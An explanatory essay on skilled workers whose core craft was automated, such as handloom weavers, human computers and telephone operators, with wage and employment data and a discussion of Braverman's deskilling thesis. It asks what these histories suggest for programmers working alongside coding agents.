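# Skilled workers whose craft was automated, and what their experience suggests for programmers and other knowledge workers

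## What it means for a craft to be automated

Over the past two centuries, machines have taken over the central skill of many occupations. Power looms did the work of handloom weavers, and dial exchanges connected the calls that telephone operators had connected by hand. Electronic computers replaced human computers, who calculated by fixed rules for observatories, armies and engineering firms. Since about 2022, AI systems have begun to take over writing software. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little human input, now draft much of the code. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes how the programmer's work is moving toward checking and repair. Many programmers ask whether they are in a similar position to these earlier workers.

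The answer depends a good deal on which earlier workers one has in mind. A programmer who blogs as joaoabbottgribben thought of the weavers in the time of the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, with the difference that the programmer, and not an employer, owned the machine. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) compares programmers with compositors, the printing workers who set type, and argues that as machines took over the standard steps, human work shifted toward design and the judgement of quality. Whether the compositors themselves got that better work is a separate question, and comparisons of this kind go wrong mostly by running separate questions together. A few definitions help:

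- A *craft* is skilled work that takes a long time to learn and in which the worker controls how to do the job. A hand compositor served an apprenticeship of several years and decided how to space each line.
- The *core skill* is the ability that made workers in an occupation hard to replace. For a coal hewer it was getting coal out of the seam with a pick without bringing down the roof.
- A *task* is one separable piece of the work that makes up a job, such as counting out banknotes in the job of a bank teller.
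- *Deskilling* is a change in a job after which it needs less training or judgement. A lathe operator who follows a printed card, where an earlier machinist chose the speed and the depth of cut, has a deskilled job.
- *Displacement* is the loss of a job or a task to a machine. An operator whose exchange goes over to dial loses the job; a bookkeeper with a new adding machine loses only the adding.
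- An *incumbent* is a worker already in the occupation when the machine arrives, for instance a woman at the switchboard on the day of the changeover.
- An *entrant* is a person who would have joined the occupation later, such as a girl in the same town who would have applied to the exchange on leaving school.
- *New work* means kinds of job that did not exist, or not in that industry, before the change. Punched-card operator is an example, and Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, lists it both among the jobs that automation created and among those that have since vanished.

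A fall in the total number of jobs doesn't show whether existing workers lost their jobs or newcomers found fewer openings, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Feigenbaum and Gross separated them in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a study of American telephone exchanges. They used census records to follow existing operators over time, and looked separately at the wider population of each city.

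### A task, a core skill or a market

People say that an occupation has "gone to the machines" after at least three quite different events.

In the mildest form of automation, a machine takes over one task and the job survives. Cash machines took over much of the cash handling in American banks, but *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew after the machines became common. Branches now cost less to run, so banks opened more of them.

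Automation is more serious when the machine takes over the core skill, because the work then passes to other people or the job disappears. Before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page, sent it to typesetters to make up, marked corrections and sent it back. New software in the 1980s let designers make the changes on a screen, and it became simpler for them to produce the finished page themselves. Bessen describes the result as designers with computers substituting for typesetters. Employment rose in one occupation and fell in the other. This complicates the compositor comparison, because the "shift toward design" happened to the industry, and typesetters shared in it only if they became designers.

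How much of the job is left also matters. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching with a tool that files expense claims for academic economists. Automatic switching covered so much of the operator's job that demand for operators fell sharply. Economists who use the expense tool spend the time it saves on other parts of their job, and demand for them may even rise.

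Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, add that the difficulty of the lost tasks can matter as much as their number. They assume that each worker must do all of the occupation's remaining tasks, and that anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one. If a machine removes the hard tasks, people with less training can do the rest, so more of them enter the occupation and pay falls. If it removes the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the harder ones, pay rises, and fewer people qualify.

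Bookkeeping and inventory work were both full of routine tasks that computers could do, but pay and employment in the two jobs moved in opposite directions between 1980 and 2018. For bookkeepers and accounting clerks, the routine tasks were mostly the easy ones. Their average real pay rose from about $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For stock and inventory clerks, the routine tasks had been the hard ones, and what remained was largely counting, stocking and weighing. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They concede another possible explanation for the bookkeepers, which is that firms already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The inventory clerks are more instructive here because their occupation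 lost its expert work and still nearly tripled in size, so we can't judge from employment alone whether a craft has survived.

In the third event, demand for the product collapses and the whole trade disappears, skilled and unskilled workers together. This can happen without any machine in the workplace. Telegraph operators lost their occupation this way when other means of communication made the telegram obsolete. Bank tellers, who fared well after the cash machine arrived, have since faced something similar. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that their employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010, and the University of Michigan's Ford School attributes the closing of branches largely to digital banking. Customers who deposit cheques by phone have less reason to visit a branch.

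British coal mining mechanised its core skill and later lost its market. In the first half of the twentieth century, mechanical cutters and conveyors took over most of the work hewers had done by hand, but mining remained a very large occupation. Our World in Data puts peak employment at about 1.2 million, in 1920. Then railways, households and eventually power stations turned to other fuels. Deep-mined output fell from 217 million tonnes in 1954 to 102 million in 1983, according to the UK government's *Coal in 2015*, and the last deep pit, Kellingley, closed in 2015. Even a miner who had kept all of the old skill would have lost the job. Evidence about pit closures is therefore little help in judging what mechanisation did to miners, and vice versa.

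Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. This is a useful corrective to forecasts that whole occupations will vanish, but it doesn't show how many workers lost their trade. Telephone operators and typesetters count as surviving occupations because some of each remained.

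### Braverman's thesis

Saving labour is one obvious reason for employers to reorganise work so that it needs less skill. The best-known account of their other reasons is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argues that employers use machines and job redesign to move knowledge from workers to management. Braverman, an American, trained as a coppersmith in a naval shipyard and worked in steel fabrication before becoming a publisher.

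He starts from the idea that an employer buys a worker's time and must then turn that time into work. As long as only the worker knows the best way to do a job and how long it should take, the worker can set the pace. An employer who wants to set the pace must first acquire that knowledge.

Braverman's main example is what the engineer Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", did to the machinist's trade. Taylor identified twelve variables in turning metal on a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Machinists judged all of these from experience. In 1880 Taylor began experiments that lasted twenty-six years and included between 30,000 and 50,000 recorded tests. He used the results to make a slide rule that gave the best combination of settings, and from then on his machinists had to follow instructions.

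Braverman drew three principles from Taylor's system. Managers gather workers' knowledge and turn it into rules. They move planning into an office, away from the people who carry out the work, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Then they use their monopoly of the knowledge to prescribe each step. Taylor was frank about the purpose, saying that his system would reach its full potential only when nearly all the machines were run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments, and who are therefore cheaper".

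Machinery extends the process because knowledge the worker once needed can be built into the machine. But Braverman did not think machinery made deskilling inevitable, though summaries of his work often omit this. In a 1975 lecture he discussed pin-making, which Adam Smith had described as about eighteen operations divided among different workers. By then a single machine did all of them, and a group of workers could have run, repaired and improved it together. Braverman argued that employers kept dividing the work because a few engineers and many low-paid machine-minders cost less than a workforce that understands the whole process.

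Braverman also answered the claim, as common in 1974 as it is now, that technology raises the average level of skill. The average can rise if engineers gain knowledge while everyone else loses it. Some of the measured rise also came from how officials classified jobs. In the 1930s the US Census Bureau put workers who tended machines into a new class, which people took to mean "semi-skilled". This ranked truck drivers above drivers of horse teams, although Braverman saw no reason to think that driving a truck took more skill.

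Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* applies the deskilling argument to coding agents, arguing that if supervising them takes less skill than writing good code, software jobs will become fewer and worse paid.

### Objections to Braverman

The main objection to the deskilling thesis is that technology also creates skill, and that its effect on a job varies between workplaces. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) broadly attacks the thesis, especially as applied to the computerisation of clerical work. Bessen's figures also support the objection. In occupations that used computers more, the share of workers with a college education rose, and so did the gap between the best and worst paid. He takes the wider pay gap as a sign that the new skills were costly to learn and only some workers learned them.

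Other critics, reviewed in Qin and Cheon's *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), thought Braverman had misjudged managers. Andrew Friedman argued that close control provokes resistance, so managers often choose "responsible autonomy", leaving workers some discretion in the hope that they will show initiative. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where men on piece rates treated beating the quota as a game, and so helped to drive their own pace. Workers in these accounts help shape their jobs, whereas Braverman's are mostly passive. Qin and Cheon conclude that the link between technology and deskilling is "neither linear nor deterministic".

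Braverman might have accepted that phrase. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily makes all work more menial. But he believed in a long-run downward trend for most workers, and the evidence since 1980 does not show one. Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks fit his account well. Their bookkeepers do not, but half a million bookkeeping jobs disappeared in the process, and the higher average pay is that of the people who stayed or joined later.

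Such data can settle only so much, however. Autor and Thompson measure expertise by how rare and specialised the words in a job's task descriptions are. A description can keep all its technical vocabulary while the worker loses any say over method or pace, which Braverman considered half of what made a craft. Pay is also an imperfect guide. *From Producing to Validating* argues that clients pay freelance programmers less for checking machine-written code, even though spotting a plausible-looking bug can take more experience than writing the function. It seems safest to read Braverman's thesis as describing a motive that many employers have had and the method by which some succeeded, and to check trade by trade whether they did. Evidence on programmers already points both ways. Some of the 331 Microsoft developers whom Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *To Boldly Go Where No One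 Has Gone Before* described entirely new kinds of work, but the researchers also warn that developers may end up approving work they can no longer judge.

### The main cases

Most of the historical evidence comes from five occupations. The dates are rough, because old and new methods usually ran side by side for decades. By 1940, for example, 60 per cent of the exchanges in the AT&T telephone system were dial, and operators still worked the rest.

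| Occupation | Machine | Rough dates | Core skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers (Britain) | Power loom | 1810s–1850s | Weaving even cloth by hand and eye |
| Compositors (Britain and US) | Typecasting machines with keyboards; later phototypesetting and computers | 1890s onwards; 1960s–1980s | Setting and spacing metal type |
| Coal hewers (Britain) | Mechanical cutters and conveyors | 1900s–1950s | Getting coal by hand and judging seam and roof |
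| Human computers (Britain and US) | Punched-card machines, then electronic computers | 1930s–1960s | Long calculation without error |
| Telephone operators (US) | Automatic (dial) switching | 1920s–1970s | Connecting calls quickly at a switchboard |

Most of these people worked with their hands, but their experience may still apply to programmers. Weber argues that automation has always replaced more than muscle, and gives the example of the pattern-weaving looms of eighteenth-century France, which were controlled by punched paper and replaced the intricate skill of master weavers. Human computers are the clearest case, since they produced only information.

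The quality of the record varies widely from row to row. Compositors read and spelled for a living, and their unions kept minutes and printed journals. Handloom weavers petitioned Parliament, whose inquiries recorded their evidence. Craftsmen in general were readers. Braverman notes that good apprenticeships came with subscriptions to trade journals, and that Britain's mechanics' institutes, which offered lectures and libraries, had more than 200,000 members in the mid-nineteenth century. The laundresses and fire stokers on Weber's list of vanished workers had far less access to such resources, and few people wrote down what they thought. Testimony therefore comes disproportionately from organised and literate workers, most of them men with a recognised trade to defend, and it probably makes both pride in the old work and organised resistance look more common than they were. Census records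 like those Feigenbaum and Gross used partly correct this bias, because enumerators tried to count everyone, but they list a telephone operator's occupation and industry without recording how she felt about losing her job.

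## How human calculation was divided up before machines took it over

The history of human computers shows that employers can simplify a job long before a machine can do it. Astronomers were splitting calculations into routine steps by the 1760s, and people did those steps by hand until calculating machines became common in offices in the early twentieth century.

### Comets, almanacs and logarithms

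In the 1750s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues, Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, divided up the work of calculating when the comet whose return Edmond Halley had predicted would arrive. The pull of the large planets changes the comet's timing, and no single formula gives the size of the effect, so they had to calculate it step by step along the orbit. The comet passed closest to the sun a couple of days outside the two-month window they had announced, which was still a tenfold improvement on Halley's prediction, according to The New Atlantis. Its review of David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* quotes his view that dividing the mathematical labour was Clairaut's more important innovation. At this stage the division saved time but didn't reduce the skill required, since all three knew astronomy.

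The British *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigators, first appeared in the 1760s. The Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, sent its calculations to people who worked at home, much as merchants sent patterns to cottage weavers. Each received a set of rules and printed forms showing which of fourteen books of tables to consult at each step. The historian Lorraine Daston (2018), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, stresses that this was not yet mechanical work. One person calculated a whole month of the Moon's positions from start to finish and chose their own hours. William Dunkin, a former miner, did this for years from his home in Cornwall. In 1831, for reasons unrelated to machines, the almanac centralised its computing in a London office and kept only Dunkin from the old network. He regretted the move for the rest of his life because he lost his home and his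 independence.

The French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work much more finely. In 1791 he took on some 200,000 logarithms, to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way, with three grades of worker:

- A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas.
- Seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into numbers and instructions.
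- Seventy or eighty people who knew only elementary arithmetic did the additions and subtractions, about a thousand a day.

Prony's system separated conception from execution, as Braverman later called it, and did so some ninety years before Taylor began his experiments on lathes. Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers he considered least intelligent. Nobody ever published the tables in full and few people used them, but the way he had organised the work was influential.

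### The method of differences

Prony's lowest grade of workers could produce logarithms without understanding them because the method of differences turns tabulating a formula into repeated addition. For the formula x² + x + 41, subtracting each value from the next gives a column of first differences, and doing the same to that column gives the second differences.

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
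|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

The second difference is always 2, because the value goes up by 2x + 2 when x goes up by one, and that increase grows by 2 each time. Once the first few rows exist, nobody needs the formula. For the next row, a worker adds 2 to 8 to get 10, then adds 10 to 61 to get 71. The same steps give 12 and 83 for the row after that. The worker never has to square or multiply anything, or know what x is.

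Any polynomial, meaning a formula built from whole powers of x, behaves like this, with an extra column of differences for each higher power. A logarithm is not a polynomial, so its differences never become exactly constant. But over a short enough stretch of the table, a polynomial can match the logarithm to any number of decimal places. Prony gave the hard part, choosing the polynomial and working out the starting numbers for each stretch, to the upper two grades.

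The method's weakness is that every number depends on the ones above it. Suppose a worker writes 11 instead of 10 in the column of first differences. The next three values come out as 72, 85 and 100 rather than 71, 83 and 97, and the gap keeps growing. Large computing projects therefore spent much of their labour on checking. Prony's workers did every sum in duplicate. Maskelyne gave each month to a "computer" and an "anti-computer", and a "comparer" then looked for disagreements.

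Having two people do the same calculation doubles the work, and both may make the same mistake. Mary Clem, a computer at Iowa State College in the 1930s, became known for a method that took less work, the zero check, which is an extra sum that comes to zero if the calculation is right. In the table above, for example, the first differences add up to 20, and the last value minus the first is also 20, so subtracting one from the other should give zero. If a worker adds 10 to 61 and writes 72, the result is 1 instead. The check would miss the mistaken 11, however, because the worker went on to add that number correctly. To catch that kind of error, someone has to work out an occasional value directly from the formula.

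### Babbage's conclusion, and the long wait

The British mathematician Charles Babbage saw that work in this form hardly needed a person. A machine for the formula above needs to hold only three numbers, 61, 8 and 2. At each turn it adds the third to the second and the new second to the first, always in the same order and with no decisions to make. In 1822 Babbage proposed that machinery could replace Prony's lowest grade, leaving people only to copy down the results. He also argued that an employer who divides up the work no longer pays an accomplished mathematician to do the lowest kind of arithmetic, an argument that Braverman's account of pin-making closely resembles.

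Babbage never got his Difference Engine into regular use. A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, built a working machine of the same kind in 1853, but it never went into mass production. Simpler desk calculators also spread slowly. The Arithmometer, the first to sell in any number, dates from 1820, but only about 500 were sold between 1821 and 1865. By 1910 about 18,000 were in use.

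When the *Nautical Almanac* adopted machines around 1930, who did the work changed more than how many people it took. Its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, wanted to stop using "the old-time highly-paid computers who knew nothing but logarithms", many of whom worked at home. In their place he hired half a dozen young women, all unmarried because civil service rules excluded wives. Previously he could tell one man with a master's degree to "do the Moon Transit" and collect the finished copy four or five months later. Now six or seven people did the job, following 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions. Daston reports that preparing work for the machines and their operators took up 20 or 30 per cent of the calculation, but that the new methods were still at least 20 per cent cheaper.

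This is about as clear a case of deskilling as the history of calculation offers, although the operators' work needed no less concentration, only less mathematics. On one type of machine that French railway clerks used, a single calculation took sixteen steps, and the operator had to keep checking the machine throughout. Even the railway's efficiency-minded head of accounting thought that no one could stand punching cards for more than six and a half hours a day.

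Daston also argues that historians have paid too much attention to the lowest grade of Prony's workers and too little to the algebraicists, who broke hard formulas into steps that someone else could follow. Comrie did the same for his staff and machines, and Daston calls this sort of work a rehearsal for computer programming. If she is right, programmers' closest predecessors are the people who wrote the instructions, which most human computers only carried out.

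Large offices went on using people in Prony's way after that. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, an American agency that gave jobs to the unemployed, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. About 450 clerks tabulated logarithms, exponentials and other functions, and the results eventually filled 28 volumes. A small group of mathematicians and physicists, most of whom could not find professional jobs in the Depression, planned the work. Gertrude Blanch, who led the mathematical work, had a new doctorate from Cornell and had been working for a photographic company.

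### The changeover at Langley

The best-known human computers worked at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. Langley set up its first computing pool in 1935, with five women. They took over calculations that engineers had been doing themselves and were glad to give up. According to a 1942 memorandum, engineers felt their education was being "wasted and thwarted by mere repetitive calculation", and admitted that the women were faster and more accurate.

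*When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012), a history published by NASA, describes the work of the women computers at the Langley laboratory. During a wind-tunnel test, columns of liquid in glass tubes rose and fell with the air pressure, and a camera recorded them. The computers read the heights off the film, ran the calculations with slide rules and desk calculators, and plotted the results on graph paper for the engineers. Langley had 75 women computers in 1942. The usual figure for 1946 is about 400, but sources differ on what it counts. McLennan and Gainer write that the department had by then trained about 400 women and placed them around the laboratory, while another NASA page says the department itself had grown to that size.

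Most of these women had degrees, but Langley graded them as "subprofessional" and started them at $1,440 a year, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers at $2,600. The pay was still good for a woman at the time. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined in 1942.

Black women faced further barriers. Langley began to recruit them during the war and assigned them to a segregated unit, the West Area Computers, and to separate tables in the cafeteria. All of them had to take a chemistry course before starting, including Miriam Mann, who already had a chemistry degree. Langley hired one woman for its chemistry division but sent her to the computing pool instead, because the division did not employ black staff.

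Langley acquired its first electronic computer, a Bell machine, in 1947. A group of human computers under Sara Bullock programmed it by punching data and instructions onto tape. But the laboratory went on employing people to calculate into the 1970s, and it hired Christine Darden as a human computer in 1967. NASA closed the West Area unit in 1958 because it was abolishing segregated facilities, not because of automation. According to Shortform's *NASA Human Computers*, a summary of Margot Lee Shetterly's book *Hidden Figures*, nine women were left in the unit by then, and many of the others had already moved to jobs elsewhere in the laboratory.

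### Did the computers become programmers?

In a popular version of this history, the human computers simply became the first programmers. The evidence comes mainly from ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army during the Second World War. The army had recruited about 200 women to calculate firing tables, which told gunners how to aim. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) recounts how six of them learned to program the new machine. They had no manual, so they worked out what it could do from its wiring diagrams. They could eventually trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube, and one of them, Betty Jean Jennings, thought they did so at least as well as the engineers. Light concludes that this would be hard to call deskilling.

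The six were 3 per cent of the 200, however, and the army chose them rather haphazardly. Herman Goldstine, the officer in charge, remembered picking six of the best. But in *The Women of ENIAC* (Fritz, 1996), Lila Todd, who supervised one of the computing sections in Philadelphia, recalled that eight supervisors each had to name one person they could spare from urgent work. The supervisors were not eligible, because the army did not want to interrupt work on the firing tables. So experience counted against Todd, who had a mathematics degree and had helped to set up the Philadelphia group. She did not get to ENIAC until 1951.

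Having a degree seems to have mattered more than its subject. The Philadelphia unit had first recruited mathematics graduates, then graduates in other subjects, and finally women straight from high school. All six programmers had been to college, and the U.S. Army lists two who studied subjects other than mathematics. Elizabeth Snyder studied English and journalism, and Marlyn Wescoff studied social studies and English.

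Most of the others had stopped computing before electronic machines could have taken their jobs. The army moved its Philadelphia computers to Maryland in November 1945, and Todd recalled that few chose to go. One who did, Ruth Rauschenberger, worked on bombing tables until 1950 and then left to raise a family. Across the country, the government cancelled most of its wartime research projects. According to a 1948 Labor Department bulletin quoted by Light, male veterans and the permanent staff of research institutions filled the few mathematical jobs that remained, and women went back to teaching or to insurance offices. The main cause was a fall in demand for calculation, made worse by a preference for hiring men, though a historian who looked only at the number of women computers before and after ENIAC would probably attribute the decline to the machine.

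The closest figure to a staff survival rate for a whole organisation comes from the Mathematical Tables Project. When it closed in New York in 1948, roughly 25 of its members moved to the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. That is about one for every eighteen of the original 450 clerks, but the comparison is loose. The relief programme had ended five years earlier, many clerks must have left for other work during the war, and the 25 may have included planners as well as clerks.

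For those who stayed in computing, a lot depended on the employer. Early managers saw programming as an extension of women's clerical work, which helped women get programming jobs. But the Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren used male operators on a similar machine. At NACA's Ames laboratory in California, according to the Online Archive of California, the director put a man in charge of the new electronic computing unit in 1952, and Amelia Reid, who had been a human computer there, worked under him. At Langley, a woman ran the group that programmed the Bell computer, and women could stay on after marriage, which was unusual. Ruth Lichterman, the last of ENIAC's original six programmers to leave, left to get married, as the others had.

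Several women still built long careers. Snyder, under her married name, Holberton, programmed UNIVAC, a later electronic computer, and wrote an early routine for automatic programming. Dorothy Vaughan, who had run the West Area unit, learned the programming language FORTRAN. Others advanced through work other than programming. Katherine Johnson left the West Area pool within weeks of arriving in 1953 and became known for calculating the paths of spaceflights. Darden had already studied programming at college when Langley hired her. After five years of computing and programming without a promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms, and she later earned a doctorate and became an engineer.

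Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, takes the opposite view to Light and classes the arrival of the digital computer as displacement and deskilling of human computers. Part of the difference is that Light describes what six women learned, while Guest describes what happened to the ability to calculate, which did lose its value. But Guest's label overstates the electronic computer's role. Comrie's office had replaced expert computers with cheaper staff and desk machines fifteen years before ENIAC, and the employer of the women who calculated for the army already ranked their work below a profession.

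Nobody seems to have counted how many human computers became programmers or engineers and how many left. No complete list of names exists even for NACA and NASA, though The Human Computer Project has been trying to compile one. Most surviving stories are about women who stayed. Beverly Golemba's 1994 study of Langley, for example, drew on interviews, and the catalogue of the *Beverly E. Golemba papers* names thirteen participants, including Vaughan, the engineer Mary Jackson, and Vera Huckel and Helen Willey, whose careers there lasted decades. A woman who computed for three years and then went back to teaching was much less likely to be interviewed. Finding out what usually happened would mean tracing everyone on an old payroll through later records, as Feigenbaum and Gross used the census to trace telephone operators.

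## What machines did to handloom weavers' pay and numbers

Wage and employment figures for British cotton workers cover much of the nineteenth century, whereas nobody knows what most human computers earned over their working lives. Parliament investigated the handloom weavers' troubles several times, and in 1910 George Wood used official evidence and other records to estimate pay and the number of workers across the cotton industry.

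The two main steps in making cloth are spinning, which twists fibre into yarn, and weaving, which interlaces the yarn on a loom. Machines took over spinning from about 1770 and most weaving from the 1820s. In the first part of the period between, hand weavers prospered because of the spinning machines that had put hand spinners out of work.

### The hand spinners

Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain spun wool, cotton or flax by hand, nearly all of them women, with some children. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that they made up 8 per cent of the population, and thinks spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming. Women fitted it around other work, and in months when farms weren't hiring it could be the only paid work in the village.

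*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Machines for wool and flax came later.

Weaving may well have absorbed the spinners who lost work in the cotton districts, but it can't have done so for Britain as a whole. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose by about 132,000 between 1788 and 1820. Even if former spinners had taken all of those places, weaving would have employed less than a fifth of the 700,000. Many economists of the time nevertheless thought the change had been fairly painless. Workers rioted against spinning machines in the 1770s, but the riots stopped after 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara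 Hammond, writing in 1919, explained that growing trade soon absorbed anyone who had lost work, and that weaving had room for the surplus. Acemoglu and Johnson accept the Hammonds' account.

Britain kept no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider searched more than 200 written sources for reports of what work women could get. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a government commission on poor relief asked parishes about work for women. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work and another 14 per cent reported none. Among the places that appear in both surveys, Schneider found that more than 40 per cent had spinning in Young's time. By 1834 none of them did, and half reported only little or irregular work for women.

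The parish replies are better evidence that work was scarce than of the reason for it. Parishes paid for poor relief, so they had some motive to stress hardship, and much besides spinning had changed in sixty years. Still, a number of them mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Factory jobs did not make up for the lost work. In 1851 the jobs that the new machines had directly created employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. An earlier paper by Schneider, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s and finds that they probably varied with who was in the household and what other work was nearby.

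### From good years to collapse

People still had to weave the machine-made yarn. Weavers worked at home or in small workshops, and a newcomer could learn the trade quickly and start with little money. By one account, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week during the "golden age" between about 1780 and 1800.

The power loom ended those high earnings. In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, Allen (2018) argues that they had also made it worthwhile to develop the loom sooner, because they raised the value of the labour it could save. A machine that saves a week of weaving is worth twice as much when a weaver earns 40 shillings a week as when he earns 20. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast, and one boy minding two of them could produce as much as fifteen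 hand weavers.

Wood's wage estimates begin in 1806, when the weavers' best years were already over. Handloom weavers then averaged 240 old pence (one pound) a week, about double what cotton factory workers earned. Their average fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830. Factory pay stayed close to 120 pence, at 121 in 1806 and 124 in 1820.

Weavers' households were worse off than the averages suggest, because their costs didn't fall along with their pay. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 25 in 1819. Loom repairs, rent and similar charges took a little over 5 shillings in both years, so the amount left for food, clothes and everything else fell from about 47 shillings to 20, and it was under 8 by 1833.

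These numbers are uncertain. Merchants paid by the piece, so earnings varied widely among weavers. Much of the evidence also comes from inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, and petitioners may exaggerate. But the Hammonds found the same decline in reports from people with no sympathy for the weavers. Weekly earnings may understate the fall in pay, because weavers seem to have worked much longer hours as rates dropped. By the 1830s they were generally thought to work fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

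The power loom may not have caused the whole collapse. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's paper, attributes the collapse in wages to the loom's spread between 1800 and 1820. But much of the fall came while power looms were still rare. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers. Average pay across the cotton industry, hand and factory workers together, fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815 and 108 in 1820. Factory pay hardly moved, so almost all of the fall was in weavers' pay, and more than half of it had happened by 1815. The Colne family's earnings dropped by nearly half from 1814 to 1816.

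Pay more likely fell early on because so many people had taken up weaving. The number of handloom weavers almost doubled between 1788 and 1813, and nothing kept newcomers out. The power loom better explains why pay never recovered and why the trade eventually disappeared.

### Why people stayed, and why others joined

Wood's employment figures show how slowly the weavers left.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Total |
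|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | 394,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 | 330,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

Between 1806 and 1820, handloom weavers' pay fell by nearly 60 per cent, while the trade gained 56,000 people. Joining was reasonable at first, because until about 1815 a handloom weaver still earned more than a factory worker, even after years of falling pay, and worked at home.

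After 1815 factory work paid better, and historians disagree about why so few weavers took it. David Landes attributed it to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence. E. P. Thompson was more sympathetic in *The Making of the English Working Class*, the classic account of these workers. The whole family had worked around the loom, with small children winding bobbins and older ones checking the cloth for faults, and they could talk, sing and choose when to eat. In a mill, a weaver became a "hand" under someone else's discipline.

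Preference can't have been the whole reason weavers stayed at their looms, because for a long time there weren't enough factory jobs for them. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820. If all those jobs had gone to handloom weavers, 85 per cent of the weavers of 1820 would still have been at their looms. In practice, women and children made up most of the early factory workforce. Spinning was already mechanised, no other industry nearby was booming, and enclosure had reduced the common land that might have helped a family go back to farming. Factory owners also had an understanding among themselves not to hire people who had left another local employer.

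The 1820s are a better test of the weavers' preferences, because factory employment grew by about half between 1820 and 1831 while the number of handloom weavers apparently stayed at 240,000. But that figure looks more like a repeated estimate than a count. The totals also don't show who was weaving. Fathers may have kept weaving while their children went to the mill, or poorer newcomers may have replaced older weavers who left.

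When handloom weaving did shrink, it lost jobs faster than the factories added them. Between 1831 and 1847 the number of handloom weavers fell by 187,000, while factories added 90,000 jobs. Total employment in cotton did not pass its 1831 level again until some time after 1856. By 1862 it was 28,000 higher than in 1831, so comparing only those two years hides the losses in between.

### How a labour-saving machine can add jobs

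Machines reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth throughout this period, but employment in cotton still rose for long stretches. The number of jobs in an industry equals its output multiplied by the labour needed for each unit. A machine reduces the labour per unit, but if it also makes the product cheaper, people buy more. Employment rises when the growth in output outweighs the fall in labour per unit.

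The demand elasticity, the percentage rise in sales that follows a one per cent fall in price, determines which effect is larger. Suppose 1,000 workers make 1,000 rolls of cloth a week, and a machine halves both the labour needed to make a roll and its price. If the elasticity is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies sales by two to the power of the elasticity.

- At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to about 2,830 rolls. Each now takes half a worker, so the industry employs about 1,414 people, a rise of 41 per cent.
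- At an elasticity of 1, sales double to 2,000 rolls and employment stays at 1,000.
- At an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise only to about 1,414 rolls, and employment falls to 707, a drop of 29 per cent.

The assumption that the price halves is generous. It holds if labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. Suppose wages are half the cost of a roll, and raw cotton and other expenses are the rest. Halving the labour per roll then cuts the price by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54 per cent, but employment still falls by 23 per cent.

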